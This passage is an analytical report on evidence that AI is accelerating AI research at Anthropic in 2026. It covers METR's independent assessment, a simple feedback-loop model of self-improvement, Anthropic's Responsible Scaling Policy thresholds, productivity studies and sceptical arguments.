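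In November 2026, Robin Hanson argued that AI's gains in mathematics and coding may not spread to other kinds of work. A survey of more than 5,000 executives at ordinary firms, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, gives his view some support. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three.

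Slow adoption could explain much of this, as it did with electric motors. Narrow progress could also become broad. An AI system that was good only at optimising algorithms might find an algorithm that could learn a new job from a few examples, which developers could then use almost anywhere.

Hanson's argument is more of a problem for forecasts of economic growth than for the research loop, because so much AI research consists of mathematics and code. The loop could still stall on the parts of research that are harder to check, such as deciding which experiment to run. In an Anthropic test of such decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. This suggests that judgement has improved somewhat along with coding, at least within AI research.

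### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and data on staffing and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

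The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that the pace of progress has doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate is less certain, and the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

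METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but considered this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and its fully autonomous contributions are still less important.

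METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so it has little confidence in this conclusion.

The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's practical effects.

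Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR could disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, but the public still has to trust its judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so at least it wasn't confirming what it already believed.

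### How a weak loop can double the pace

A loop strength of 0.59 is compatible with METR's result. Suppose that hiring people and buying chips would raise AI capability by 10 percent a year with no help from AI. With the loop, the first 10 percent leads to a further 5.9 percent, then 3.5 percent and so on, for a total of about 24 percent. In general, a loop that stays below 1 eventually multiplies growth from outside inputs by:

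1/(1 − loop strength)

At a loop strength of 0.59, growth is about 2.4 times what it would be without AI. If AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, with a loop strength of 0.2, the multiple at that time was 1.25. Going from 1.25 to 2.4 is an acceleration of about 1.95 times, almost exactly what METR measured.

The loop strength can also be calculated from METR's result. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra growth, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Assuming AI contributed nothing before and has already had its full effect, this implies a loop strength of 0.42. The ends of METR's confidence interval give 0.29 and 0.59.

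But the full effect may not have arrived yet, and a single year of data can't show whether the pace will level off. Both cases in the next table start with no AI feedback and assume that r is 1, researchers and experimental compute together triple each year, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. The exponent β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, determines how fast the loop takes effect.

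| Pace of progress compared with no AI feedback | Loop strength 0.59, β = 1 | Loop strength 1.2, β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| After two years | 2.3 times | 7 times |
| Later | levels off at 2.4 times | rises without limit within three years |

Both cases fit METR's measurement but lead to very different futures. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, naively extrapolating the trend gives superintelligence within a year. The acceleration compounds only if the loop strength is at or near 1, or rising towards it.

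The loop strength is quite likely rising, since Cunningham and colleagues think research effort has been responding more strongly to capability. The pace of progress is very sensitive to further increases. A loop strength of 0.75 would eventually make progress 4 times as fast as without feedback, and 0.9 would make it 10 times as fast.

In an August 2025 survey by METR, superforecasters gave a median 8 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and experts gave 20 percent. A loop strength of 0.59 would come close to tripling growth in capability without self-sustaining acceleration.

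### Anthropic's own measures

As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in that month's system card for Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz, and about 1.7 times in the later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

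Whether the pace of progress has doubled matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. As Cotra describes it, the policy has a threshold that Anthropic reaches if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it.

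METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't settle whether the rate of progress has doubled, because the confidence interval includes values on both sides of 2. METR also compared recent progress with a 19-month average, which may be slower than the fastest sustained rate before AI helped. A company that required the doubling to last for some time could reasonably have said in September that the threshold had not been met. But a threshold that a company can confirm only after months of very fast progress gives little warning.

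Anthropic also has an earlier warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed this threshold.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to measure. He promised that within weeks the company would report on its pace of progress and its position under the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

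Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. By Amdahl's law, even if Claude did this 26 percent instantly, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast. This fits METR's finding that most of the speed-up still comes from AI helping people with the rest of the work.

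### The public record and earlier accelerations

Publicly released models don't show the same acceleration. Between August 2025 and September 2026, the best ECI score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the earlier trend. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

One explanation is that labs now wait longer to release their best models, so the public record lags. Another is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts behind and catches up improves faster than the frontier does, even without help from AI. METR's concern about Anthropic's slow early progress makes this plausible, but catching up can hardly explain the whole effect if the unreleased models are well ahead of anything on sale.

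Progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The researchers fitted several curves to the measures and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting, because a flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly.

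Epoch AI reports that progress on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nearly doubled in pace in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40 percent that October. Both accelerations were caused by the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They came before companies had useful coding agents, so AI doing AI research can't explain much of either.

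A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress once, without any feedback loop. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the baseline already includes most of the earlier acceleration, and Anthropic's speed-up is additional to it. But the speed-up since October 2025 could include another one-off improvement. METR believes AI accounts for a growing share of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for this.

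### Reported and measured productivity

People who use AI say it helps them far more than experiments have shown. In METR's survey of May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own employees, who knew about earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains, gave lower estimates than any other group.

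Experiments from about the same time as the first of those estimates found a loss. When METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on the tasks of experienced open-source developers in early 2025, tasks with AI took 19 percent longer. METR's update of February 2026 gives results from a later study:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the early 2025 study | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
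| Members of that group who took part again | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
| Newly recruited developers | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

Taking 18 percent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, which is far from double. But the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to drop out of the later study, so the true gain could be much higher. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025 but can't say by how much. The study also tested older AI than Anthropic's staff now use.

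The amount of code Anthropic produces suggests a larger gain. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If code has a third of the weight in research and the inputs are neither complements nor substitutes, eight times as much code doubles output. If half the new code is padding, output is only 1.6 times as high. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

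The self-reports from inside Anthropic are the most extreme. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, an increase this fast could put the loop above the threshold. If research effort had really doubled, the loop would be above the threshold as long as the new model scored less than 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. If staff have only a third of the weight in research, the gap would have to be less than about 1.5 points.

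METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals could be compatible with a doubling for the company. By Amdahl's law, if employees work 12 times as fast on 55 percent of what limits progress, the whole process becomes twice as fast.

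The self-reports and experiments can't be used to estimate the middle factor in the loop, because the self-reports depend on people's impressions of their own productivity and the experiments are too old. METR's measurement of Anthropic's overall progress avoids both problems, but separating AI's contribution from other causes requires the redacted evidence.

### The case for doubt

Ramez Naam asked in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) why AI's higher scores weren't showing up in real research. He interpreted OpenAI's results on its actual research tasks as showing no improvement. If he is right, a gain of several ECI points has barely increased what AI can do for OpenAI's researchers. The middle factor would then be close to zero for autonomous research, even if staff report feeling faster.

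The results in the company system cards that Cunningham and colleagues review are more mixed. AI generally beats people who have between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but it rarely solves complex debugging problems. A lab can gain a great deal from AI's skill at optimisation even if its debugging doesn't improve. AI can also get faster, cheaper or better at helping people with tasks it can't finish alone, even while its success rate stays flat. Naam's evidence therefore counts more strongly against imminent full automation than against the assisted speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

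The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas point out that each unit of progress is getting more expensive. Suppose a lab triples its research spending every year. If its models gain the same number of ECI points each year, the cost per point triples. Even if the yearly gain doubles, the cost per point rises by half. On this view, progress that looks like AI improving itself comes largely from investors paying for much more research.

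Rising costs don't rule out a self-sustaining loop, since chip research also had a high return despite getting harder. But they show how much progress still depends on outside money. At a loop strength of 0.59, with r and β both at 1, if the number of researchers and chips stopped increasing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would halve each time efficiency rose about fivefold.
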